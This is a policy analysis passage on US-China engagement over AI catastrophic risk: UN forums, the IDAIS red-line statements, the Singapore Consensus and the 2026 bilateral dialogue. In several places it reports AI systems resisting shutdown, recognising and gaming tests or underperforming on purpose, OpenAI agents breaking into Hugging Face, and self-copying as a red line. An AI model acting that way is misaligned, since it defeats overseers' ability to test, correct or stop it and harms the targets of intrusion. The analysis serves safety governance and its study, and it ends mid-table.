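Jia Guide, China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, spoke in a discussion on closing AI divides. Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026) reports that he wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance, with capacity-building as its focus. He also defended "digital sovereignty", which he defined as a country's right to choose AI products without having to take sides. He was presumably referring to American efforts to keep other countries from relying on Chinese technology.

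Xinhua's account of Jia's speech contains nothing about weapons or loss of control. Both speakers were mainly interested in which countries use AI and what they gain from it. The two governments compete for customers in this area, so that subject gave them little reason to exchange anything about safety.

UN officials talked more about safety, though often about different dangers. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, put safety first among his four priorities, ahead of human rights, capacity and transparency, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). He particularly wanted to protect children from manipulation and abuse. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, spoke about sexual deepfakes of women and girls. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, a co-chair of the Dialogue, came closer to the concerns raised at Bletchley when he asked for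 safety by design and meaningful human oversight, as quoted in IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026).

It was the scientists who raised catastrophic risk. The Panel presented its preliminary report on the first day. In the accompanying press release, Bengio had warned that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users. *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), published by China's state news agency Xinhua, repeated the warning, so the subject was apparently not off limits for Beijing.

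The terms of reference ask the co-chairs for a summary of each session, which they can write without every country's consent, so governments did not have to negotiate a declaration in Geneva. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) overstates the session's unity by reporting that the Dialogue itself had "called for" such a system. China and the United States had at least endorsed the same text at the New Delhi summit five months earlier.

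The harder negotiations are due at the next session, in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. These will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact. At that review, the Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue should continue. The United States can't veto either body in the Assembly, but it can refuse to support a common text.

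### How much the Panel has written about catastrophic risk

The preliminary report covers many subjects, from farming and schools to elections and child safety. Its two sections on AI agents and on security take up parts of five of its 36 pages, not counting the summary and references. Some of that space is about other matters, such as electronic waste.

Loss of control comes up in about half a dozen places, usually for a sentence or two. The members' main point is that there is no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. They cite laboratory experiments in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. They also explain that ordinary tests may miss the problem because a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over.

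Cybersecurity gets the most detailed treatment, including a two-page account of what Anthropic's Mythos and similar models can do. Their ability to find and reproduce software flaws helps both people who repair software and people who attack it. One model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. On 1,507 tasks that require reproducing a known weakness in real software, the best models succeeded 83.1 per cent of the time, up from 22.6 per cent a year before.

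The members wrote much less about weapons, partly because military uses are outside their mandate. They wrote that AI is gradually reducing the expertise needed to make biological agents, but that scientists do not yet understand how large the danger is or when it could lead to a deliberate pandemic. They listed this among the gaps in the evidence.

The caution also comes from how the Panel works. Ressa told reporters that a finding needed broad scientific consensus to enter the report, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Members did not have to endorse every point. The Panel had 40 members from 37 countries and only three months, so it was unlikely to produce a detailed assessment of pathogens.

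In July the Panel's members said they planned briefs on subjects such as the environment, child safety and how well AI rules work. Also in July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The Panel assessed this incident in its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which it released on 21 September.

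The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), describes three conditions for loss of control: an AI system has a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that let it do so. Bengio said all three had occurred together in a real system. The members did not predict a severe loss of control, but they also did not treat uncertainty as proof that such systems will remain controllable. They saw basic cybersecurity failures as the immediate lesson and training methods that lead agents to adopt their own goals as the deeper worry.

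The change of subject supports the view that forums choose their subjects in response to events. The Panel published the brief about two months after the attack, which shows that it can respond quickly. Its members included Chinese and American experts, although the incident involved an American company and the United States had voted against the Panel's membership. China had wanted capacity-building treated as a core issue, but the members wrote their first brief on loss of control.

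### Development and control in China's statements

Chinese officials have spoken at the UN for years about loss of control over AI. In July 2023, at the Security Council's first debate on AI, China's ambassador Zhang Jun compared AI to a runaway horse that people must keep in check. That October, Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a policy statement in which China asks developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control. Jia referred to the initiative in Geneva, but as a contribution to capacity-building.

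Chinese diplomats seem to emphasise different parts of China's position on AI depending on the audience. At the General Assembly and in Geneva they were speaking largely to developing countries, and a speech about rogue AI would have won China few votes there. Those countries want computers, training and a say in the rules, which the Group of 77 also demanded in its statements.

Capacity-building is arguably part of safety. The Panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. A government without testers has to rely on what the developer tells it. Money for computers and training could let these countries test a model themselves before using it in a hospital or a power grid.

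But "capacity-building" can also cover programmes that do nothing for safety. If China trained 100 foreign officials to install Chinese models in government offices, their countries would use more AI and might buy more of it from China, yet nobody would know more about how those models fail. If the officials instead learned to test models for cyberattack skills, the training would belong in a discussion of catastrophic risk. It would therefore be more useful to look at what a programme teaches than at whether China calls it development or security.

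Equal representation has a similar limit. Jia asks for the UN to be the main channel because small states count as much as large ones there. That is fair to countries that have had little say, but it puts no particular duty on China as the home of leading developers. A government can support an equal vote for Rwanda or Uruguay without disclosing how its own companies test their models.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

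China's other large project is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in Shanghai in July 2025. The Chinese government said the organization was meant to promote cooperation on innovation, widen developing countries' access to AI, and coordinate national strategies, rules and technical standards. The government suggested Shanghai as the headquarters.

Tanner and colleagues reported in the summer of 2026 that 29 countries had agreed to found the organization. The agreement is only an early stage, because governments usually still have to complete their own legal procedures, pay for a secretariat and settle a programme of work. The list of founding members shows which countries support the idea, but it is much weaker evidence of what the organization will be able to do.

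Safety is among its tasks only in a broad sense. Coordinating rules and standards could include tests for dangerous capabilities, but the original description does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The other two purposes are about spreading AI, so a member would probably learn more about using Chinese models than about how they might go wrong.

The proposal is also somewhat at odds with Jia's demand that the UN be the main channel. China can answer that the UN would debate principles while the new organization did practical work, much as the network of safety institutes does for its members. That division would be reasonable if the organization's standards were open to outsiders. If only its members wrote them, American developers would have the same complaint that Chinese officials make about the network.

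The absence of the United States matters more for engagement between Americans and Chinese than the organization's exact purpose does. Even an excellent Chinese programme on loss of control would not by itself bring the two countries' specialists together. It could still help indirectly if a country in both groups passed methods between them, as Singapore already can between the network and a Chinese institute.

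### When a seat counts as engagement

At the UN, China can attend, speak, vote and help write the text, which is better access than it had at Seoul. This access does not include technical work, because neither the Dialogue nor the Panel runs tests.

Access is also a poor measure of engagement if the other country rejects the forum. The Panel counted 59 notable AI models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else. The two countries produced 94 of the 107 models, or about 88 per cent, but have only two of the 193 votes in the General Assembly. The Assembly can outvote the United States, but doing so does not give it information about unreleased American models.

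The Panel has a similar problem with information. Its members observed that companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. Its account of Mythos draws on reports from Anthropic and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. The American government could help the Panel get independent evidence, perhaps through its own testers, but it has no reason to while it thinks the Panel should not exist.

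Businesses have been less reluctant than Washington. After the Dialogue, the UN launched the AI for Good Global Commission, whose more than 40 members include executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the commission's mandate as widening access, increasing trust and narrowing digital divides. Its American and Chinese members have good reason to cooperate, but the commission was not set up to discuss catastrophic risk.

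Asked how the UN could give poorer countries real power over AI rules, Baerbock said that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". A rule that so many governments accept is likely to be vague, and safety rules usually need technical detail to be useful.

Defenders of the UN can reply that it does not have to produce detailed rules to be worthwhile. It can, for example, provide a common vocabulary. The Panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Because the Panel includes experts from China, the United States and 35 other countries, its definition has a better claim to neutrality than one from Washington or Beijing would.

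Suppose an agent in a Shanghai laboratory copies itself to a server in Frankfurt, and engineers delete both copies three hours later. A Chinese official might say that nobody lost control, because the engineers stopped the agent. An American might answer that they had failed to constrain it for three hours. The definition allows both readings because it does not specify whether people lose control when they fail at one of the three things or only when they fail at all three. The two officials would at least know which word they disagreed about, and they would have to settle its meaning before they could agree on when to warn each other.

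The UN also includes countries that neither camp usually consults. According to UN figures that the Panel cites, 118 countries take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, so people in some of these countries who speak those languages may find gaps in the safeguards that testers working in English or Chinese have missed. Once anyone can download a dangerous model, a government in East Africa or South America may have to deal with the damage as much as one in Europe.

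The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a modest form of engagement. Two Chinese and two American members belong to a group that discusses catastrophic risk and publishes shared conclusions about it, which is more than the official speakers did in Geneva. Full reports may reach readers in China less easily than readers in English-speaking countries, since the page for the Panel's *Preliminary Report* offers the summary in Chinese but the complete text only in English and French.

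The United States will have to decide whether to take part in the consultations for May 2027, a choice it did not face in Geneva. If it does, its diplomats can press for common understandings that include loss of control and misuse by terrorists, subjects on which China has already signed general statements. If it stays away, China and the Group of 77 will have much more influence over the text, which will probably put capacity-building first.

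## What meetings of scientists have achieved

Scientists from China and the West began meeting about catastrophic risk in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, and kept discussing it after the summits turned to other subjects. They have signed statements far more specific than anything both governments have agreed to. It is harder to show that officials have acted on these statements.

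### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Four computer scientists started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS): Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and two professors at Tsinghua University, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. The Safe AI Forum organises the series with a different partner at most meetings, including Shanghai AI Lab in 2025 and the University of Oxford in 2026. A few dozen scientists and policy experts talk for several days, then draft and sign a joint statement.

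IDAIS has published lists of signatories for the first four meetings. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names some of those who signed at the fifth.

| Meeting | Chinese signatories include | Other signatories include | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark | The need for joint action |
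| Beijing, March 2024 | Yao, Zhang, Xue Lan, Fu Ying | Bengio, Russell, Geoffrey Hinton | Red lines |
| Venice, September 2024 | Yao, Xue, Fu, Tang Jie | Bengio, Russell, Hinton, Mary Robinson | Assurance and verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Yao, Zhang, Xue, Wei Kai | Bengio, Russell, Hinton, Sam Bowman | Deception by AI systems |
| London, April 2026 | Yao, Zhang | Bengio, Russell | Cyberattacks and biological misuse |

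Some of them work outside academia. Tang is chief scientist at the Chinese developer Zhipu, Bowman works at Anthropic, and Robinson is a former president of Ireland. Wei directs the AI institute at CAICT, the Chinese industry ministry's testing body.

The Ditchley signatories warned in general terms that coordinated global action was "critical" to prevent uncontrolled frontier AI from posing unacceptable risks to humanity. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) dates the meeting to 18–20 October, while IDAIS gives 31 October, which may be when it released the statement.

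Five months later, in Beijing, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set out five red lines that no AI system should cross: copying or improving itself without human approval, unduly seeking power, substantially helping people to design weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks on its own, and deceiving its makers or regulators about any of these. The signatories also wanted governments to register the largest models and training runs, and to close their markets to countries that failed an international audit. About half of the 24 signatories worked at Chinese institutions, including the chief executive of Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance.

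The Venice meeting considered how to verify that developers had kept to the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed "early-warning thresholds", levels of ability at which a model may be close to a red line. A model below these thresholds would need only limited testing. For a model above them, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent auditors would check the developer's claims.

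The Venice signatories also asked for research on how one state could verify another's claims, through audits, software records or mechanisms built into AI chips. McGuire, the former White House official, cites the difficulty of verification as an objection to any agreement with Beijing. The scientists did not claim to have solved this problem, but they wanted governments and philanthropists to fund the work in advance and to treat safety research as an area of cooperation separate from the wider contest between states.

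In Shanghai, the signatories no longer treated deception as only a forecast, and wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They again demanded safety assurance from developers, including monitoring after release. They also wanted an international body to coordinate standards for red lines, and AI systems designed to be safe from the start rather than made safe afterwards.

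The London meeting began ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos. Its statement, printed in full in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), is the most urgent of the five. The signatories expected that within a year, people with minimal resources would have some of the cyberattack abilities of states. They asked governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release. They wanted these levels written into a legal compact because they thought voluntary commitments were not enough. They said the United States and China had "a particular responsibility for coordination".

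Some of the London proposals would burden Chinese companies. The signatories thought delaying release was especially important for open-weight models, which developers cannot withdraw afterwards, and wanted developers to filter dangerous biological knowledge out of those models' training data. DeepSeek and Alibaba have built much of their reputation on open weights. Yao and Zhang were therefore asking Chinese as well as American companies to be careful, although neither can make a Chinese company delay a release.

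### What checking a red line would require

The first Beijing red line rules out any AI system that can copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". It covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. Developers must convincingly demonstrate that their systems will not cross the line.

The rule covers what a system can do, so a model that could copy itself would break it even if it had never tried. A tester therefore has to give the model the opportunity by putting it in a sealed network, perhaps with an instruction to copy itself, and recording how far it gets. To succeed, the model has to obtain its own weights, find another computer with enough memory, move the files there and start a working copy.

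Suppose the model fails all 100 attempts. If its true success rate were 3 per cent and the attempts were independent, the chance of 100 failures would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the tester can be fairly confident that the rate is below 3 per cent, but not that it is zero. To show with the same confidence that the model succeeds less than once in 10,000 attempts, the tester would need about 30,000 failures in a row, and a popular model may have more opportunities than that in a day.

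The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. A model that recognised the test could fail deliberately, and 30,000 deliberate failures would not show that it was unable to succeed.

The weights of open-weight models are on public websites, so a model that can operate an ordinary server may be able to copy itself just by downloading them. Read literally, the rule might already forbid many models that anyone can use. The signatories presumably meant something more alarming, such as a copy that its makers cannot find or stop, but then the rule should specify that.

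"Improve" is even harder to test, because AI developers increasingly use their own models to build and supervise the next ones. An engineer who approves a model's changes to its successor without understanding them has given approval but arguably not much assistance. Two countries could adopt the Beijing wording and still disagree about whether the engineer had broken it. They would also have to agree on a test, and a foreign inspector would need access to weights or records that companies guard closely.

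### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government brought together a larger and more technical group on 26 April 2025, when more than 100 people from 11 countries met there to agree on which safety research is most needed. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), published in May, presents the result. Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin helped to plan the meeting with Bengio, Russell and others. The contributors came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is under American export restrictions.

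The scientists divided AI safety research into assessment, development and control. For a model that might help somebody make a pathogen, assessment means measuring how much help it gives. Development means building the model so that it lacks the knowledge or refuses to use it, and then verifying that this worked. Control means monitoring how people use the model after release and intervening when something goes wrong. These areas overlap. Tegmark and colleagues point out that a filter for questions about biological weapons can count as part of the system's design or as an outside control on it.

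The document also argues for sharing some safety research. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but exchange safety information, because a crash frightens passengers away from both. Similarly, some AI safety research gives a competitor little advantage, and an AI disaster anywhere would hurt every developer. Tegmark and colleagues suggest starting with ways to verify claims, standards for managing risk, and some evaluations. Researchers from Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment, Concordia AI in Beijing and elsewhere took up the related idea that safety is a public good in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025).

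The comparison with aircraft holds only in part. Aircraft makers share information about accidents that none of them wants, and regulators can investigate a crash in public. But the American and Chinese governments might want to use a dangerous AI ability, particularly for cyberattacks. A method for finding software flaws could help both countries repair their systems, but it could also help either one attack the other. The argument is therefore strongest for research on shared enemies and on AI systems that escape control.

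A second meeting followed on 18 and 19 May 2026, with people from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) revises the list and adds a fourth area, societal resilience. This area covers preparing for failures that developers do not prevent, for example by repairing vulnerable software faster, screening orders for synthetic DNA and reporting incidents. Growing misuse had convinced the contributors that prevention was not enough. They still listed clear, testable red lines for loss of control as a research priority, more than two years after the Beijing statement.

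Chinese industry was much better represented at the second meeting. No large Chinese AI company is on the 2025 list of contributors, but the 2026 list includes people from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. None of these companies has signed the EU code, though their employees were willing to discuss similar problems in Singapore. Two CAICT experts also contributed, as did staff from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes and the EU's AI Office. Chinese testers thus worked on a document with colleagues from the network that China has not joined. Neither list includes a US federal agency.

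A companion report on AI agents comes closest to an exchange of usable technical knowledge. It sets out ten principles, draws on leading developers' practices, and compares guidance from the United States, China, Singapore and the EU. One principle that engineers in China or the United States can apply immediately is "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the permissions it needs. For example, an agent that books flights should be able to see a calendar and make a payment, but not read every email or install software.

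Casper and Mindermann admit, however, that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. More shared research will not help much where companies lack a reason to use it. The two researchers call for stronger incentives and accountability, which scientists cannot supply.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, which has stayed closer to that summit's subject than later summits have. The second edition, published in February 2026, drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI. Other bodies, including the UN Panel, could take up wider questions.

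Bengio chairs the report, which a team of more than 30 people writes and which makes no policy recommendations. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated members to an advisory panel that comments on a draft. The writers decide which comments to accept, so China's nominee can object to a passage but cannot block it. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin are senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI belongs to the writing group.

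The United States supported the report's first edition but not the second, as Bengio confirmed, and it is not on the list of nominating countries. American academics and companies still take part. Many of the writers work at American universities, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft are among the industry reviewers. China takes part through its government and academics, but the industry reviewers include no Chinese developer.

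This matters because companies know most about unreleased models. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Chinese developers might have had similar results or might not have run such tests, and a government nominee may not be able to tell the writers which.

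The International AI Safety Report reflects less agreement about the future than about the evidence so far. It presents scenarios in which progress by 2030 slows down, continues at its present rate or accelerates dramatically, without choosing between them. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof can leave people exposed. Officials in Beijing and Washington could accept every finding in the report and still disagree about when to act.

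### Semi-official and unofficial dialogues

Security specialists hold separate, less publicized meetings. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and it has produced a glossary of AI terms.

A glossary is useful because even friendly scientists have trouble with translation. The end of the London statement gives the stakes as "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" in English, but as hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the official Chinese translation. Another passage calls on states to "commit to prevention efforts" in English, but to commit to working together on prevention in Chinese. These differences will not harm anyone, but differences of that size could matter a great deal in an incident warning or a rule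 about testing.

Some unofficial work goes directly to diplomats. INHR/CNAS (2025), a set of recommendations from a three-sided expert dialogue, is among the documents of a UN disarmament meeting. It covers the risks of combining AI with biotechnology, for example when AI designs biological material or automates research. The participants acted in a personal capacity and did not necessarily all share the views expressed, so the document does not show that any government agrees with the recommendations.

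The subject of the presidents' 2024 statement, human control over nuclear weapons, is weak evidence that the security dialogues influenced it, since both countries' armed forces had their own reasons to want people in charge of such weapons. The case that the dialogues shaped the agenda of the new official talks may be stronger. In 2026 Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua center, proposed joint emergency exercises and exchanges on testing, and MIRI records that she was already arguing in April 2025 for rebuilding trust with the United States over AI. Her proposals will count as influence only if officials adopt them.

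### Whether the ideas reach governments

The case that scientists influenced an official text is strong only if their own text came first, the two texts share unusual wording, and some person or meeting connects the scientists to the officials.

China's language on human control fails the first of these. In a July 2026 speech published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems and for AI that is "always under human control". Both calls resemble the IDAIS statements, but Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, had asked the Security Council for "effective risk warning and response mechanisms" in July 2023, three months before IDAIS first met. He also wanted people to be able to "press the stop button". Xi's wording on human control goes back to a policy statement of 20 October 2023, the last day of the first IDAIS meeting,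 at Ditchley, according to the ITU.

Scientists may still have influenced officials before IDAIS existed. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences briefed the same Security Council meeting as Zhang Jun and warned that AI might cause human extinction. The Carnegie Endowment traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. It says that leading Chinese experts' attendance at Bletchley, and their signatures on a 2023 statement about extinction, "legitimized AI safety as a potential policy priority". This is the most direct claim of influence that outside researchers have made, but it is a judgement about the general climate and does not identify a decision that the scientists changed.

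In May 2024, ministers meeting in Seoul described the danger of AI copying itself without "explicit human approval", the same three words scientists had used for that danger in the Beijing red lines two months earlier. The ministers' statement also mentioned deception and chemical and biological weapons. China did not sign it, so a statement by 27 other countries and the EU was closer to what Chinese scientists had endorsed than anything their own government had signed. The timing and wording are consistent with the scientists having influenced the ministers, but it is not clear who would have passed the phrase to them, and people at American companies and British institutes were also studying self-copying.

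On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. This account comes from an organisation close to the organisers, and a host can easily express enthusiasm without committing to anything. Four months later, Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) called for "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness", which is much less specific than the scientists' five prohibitions.

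The Beijing meeting may have influenced companies more. Zhipu's chief executive signed the red lines in March 2024, and in May his company became the first Chinese developer to sign the Seoul commitments. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, met the scientists on the second day, and 01.AI signed the commitments eleven months later. Two of the three Chinese signatories therefore had a leader who had discussed the same risks with the scientists. But neither company had published the promised framework by December 2025, so the meeting seems, at most, to have influenced their decisions to sign.

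"Early-warning thresholds" are the clearest example of an idea from these meetings reappearing in later Chinese work. The phrase appears in the Venice statement of September 2024 and again, applied to catastrophic risks, in CnAISDA's launch document of February 2025. Yao, Xue and Fu signed the Venice statement and are the best-known figures behind the launch document. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a framework whose yellow and red lines work much like the thresholds described in the Venice statement, which two of the lab's researchers had signed.

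This is good evidence that an idea moved from an international meeting into Chinese institutions, but weaker evidence about the Chinese state, because CnAISDA does not make rules and developers can ignore the Shanghai framework. The scientists in Venice had also built on the safety policies of American companies, so they may have passed the idea on rather than invented it.

A text closer to the state came from TC260, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, in September 2026. MIRI quotes the committee on "recursive self-improvement" (AI that improves itself repeatedly). The committee also listed deception and disobedience among the risks of AI models. The scientists had written about these dangers in Beijing and Shanghai, but the committee referred to industry reports of models resisting shutdown, underperforming on purpose in tests and breaking out of containment. Its members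 could have learned all this from companies' publications.

The London statement's influence is also uncertain, because Mythos had alarmed scientists and government officials at nearly the same time, and one group need not have persuaded the other. Within a month of the statement, the American treasury secretary was talking about keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, who had also worried the scientists. In July, the chair's statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) in Shanghai raised the threat of frontier AI to critical infrastructure.

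Much less is known about the meetings' influence in Washington. IDAIS describes briefings for senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai, but names no American officials at any meeting. In late April 2026, Zeng and Xue joined Senator Bernie Sanders for a public discussion, where Zeng said that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe. A sympathetic senator is a start, but influence on the federal agencies that test models or negotiate with Beijing would matter more.

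### Who attends and what they can promise

Sceptics can fairly object that the participants choose each other. Silicon UK reported that Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who attended the Beijing meeting, found "remarkable agreement" there. The agreement would be less remarkable if the organisers invited people who were already worried. Six people signed all of the first four statements: Bengio, Yao, Russell, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, and the heads of two organisations that helped run the series. Their agreement is weak evidence of what most engineers in either country believe.

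Self-selection is less of a problem for the International AI Safety Report. Governments chose its advisory panel, and its senior advisers include Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who has often criticised exaggerated claims about AI. The 2026 Singapore meeting also drew people from companies with commercial reasons to play down the risks. Points on which these larger groups agree with IDAIS, such as the need for special safeguards for open-weight models, deserve more weight.

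Chinese scientists also cannot commit their government. The Chinese contributors in Singapore spoke as individuals, as did the Americans, whose government has shown little interest in the same documents. But private and official roles are less clearly separated in China. CAICT belongs to a ministry, and Xue advises the cabinet. Such people can take an idea to officials more easily than an independent academic could, but they are also less likely to sign anything that would embarrass those officials. Their signatures are therefore useful evidence of what the government tolerates, but not of what it would accept as an obligation.

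Travel restrictions could also shrink the meetings, and lists of participants don't show who was refused a visa or never applied for one. The organisers avoided part of this problem by holding the five IDAIS meetings in Britain, China and Italy and the other conferences in Singapore, so no Chinese participant needed an American visa. Americans still had to travel to Beijing and Shanghai for two of the IDAIS meetings, which may be harder for someone with a security clearance than for a university professor. People who test models for a government are the most likely to stay at home.

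## How the two governments came to talk directly in 2026

American and Chinese officials discussed the dangers of AI from November 2023 to November 2024, and resumed in May 2026. Both governments say the new dialogue will continue, and they have agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Most of the detail about the dialogue and the agreement comes from the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

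### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, in November 2023, about two weeks after the Bletchley summit. The Los Angeles Times, which interviewed several former officials in May 2026, calls their meeting the first high-level US–China talks on the dangers of AI. Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency line between the two capitals, so the idea of an incident channel predates the agreement to create one by almost three years.

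The two presidents authorised the May 2024 talks in Geneva. A large American delegation arrived with high hopes. Four attendees told the newspaper that the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave two reasons. Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. They were also less convinced than Americans that companies would soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Chinese policy focused on using AI in factories and services, so a warning about loss of control seemed abstract.

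Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China was uninterested in AGI or unaware of its risks. He thinks Chinese developers fell behind because they lacked computing power, not because their government had chosen a different path. That would give the delegates an obvious reason to talk about export controls.

If Sullivan is right, a sufficiently alarming model could make Chinese officials take the subject more seriously in later talks, but if they already understood the danger, as Remler believes, they will keep bringing up chips anyway. Both men served under Biden, and no comparable account by a Chinese delegate is publicly known.

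Biden and Xi agreed on one point about AI in Lima, Peru, in November 2024. The Los Angeles Times describes it as keeping AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news article, describes a narrower promise, that people must decide whether to use these weapons. Under the narrower promise, an army could still use AI to search satellite images for incoming missiles, as long as a person decided whether to fire. Sullivan called the agreement "a breaking of the seal" because it showed that the two governments could agree on something about AI.

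Sullivan advised the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but they did not seem particularly interested. The new administration wanted fewer limits on AI, and in 2025 it was fighting a trade war with China. In May 2026, Aalok Mehta of CSIS still saw "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance, because they thought of AI as a winner-take-all race.

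Sullivan's Chinese counterparts feared a trap in Geneva, and so did many Americans. Past negotiations had left some distrust in Washington. American officials had come to believe that the terms on which China joined the World Trade Organization, and later an agreement on cybersecurity under President Obama, had put American companies at a disadvantage.

### From Mythos to the September agreement

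Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both governments over Claude Mythos had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026. A senior American official compared the channel to those the two countries already had in other fields, but said they had not yet decided what form it would take.

The alarm in China was about falling behind as well as about safety. Remler said many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair", and that some leaders of Chinese laboratories had said they might never catch up with their American competitors. A Chinese official could therefore have wanted talks because Mythos was dangerous, because it was American, or both.

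Senior officials held the first round of talks four months after the presidents agreed in Beijing to hold them. On 7 September, asked whether a dialogue was coming, the Chinese side said only that the two governments were in contact on AI, according to a headline on China Net, a state news site.

The round took place in New York on Sunday 20 September, as part of trade negotiations. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, and Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, led the American one. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has only one sentence about AI apart from its headline. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that on 24 September the Chinese commerce ministry called the exchange the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation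 mechanism. The two governments had already held talks on AI outside that mechanism, in Geneva, more than two years earlier.

The same round of negotiations covered tariff cuts, new councils for trade and investment, and the extension of a trade arrangement reached in Kuala Lumpur. Including AI in these talks had an advantage, because Bessent and He were in regular contact and could take an agreement straight to their presidents. However, none of the three officials named in the reports is a specialist in AI safety. The American delegation in Geneva had included technical experts, but it is not publicly known whether any took part in New York.

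Bessent afterwards told CNBC the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue and a hotline. According to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, he wanted them to work out protocols and reach a common understanding of the main risks, which he listed as runaway agents and non-state actors, including those in cyberspace. He had already been concerned about non-state actors in May, but runaway agents became more pressing after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Bessent blamed OpenAI's management for that attack and said the laboratories were free to slow down at any time.

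Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published the results in a fact sheet late on the 25th, and the Chinese foreign ministry published a one-page statement the next day.

### Two texts and two names

The two governments announced the same two measures, a dialogue and an incident channel, but worded them differently. The table compares the White House fact sheet, as described in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), with the Chinese version in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

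| Point | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
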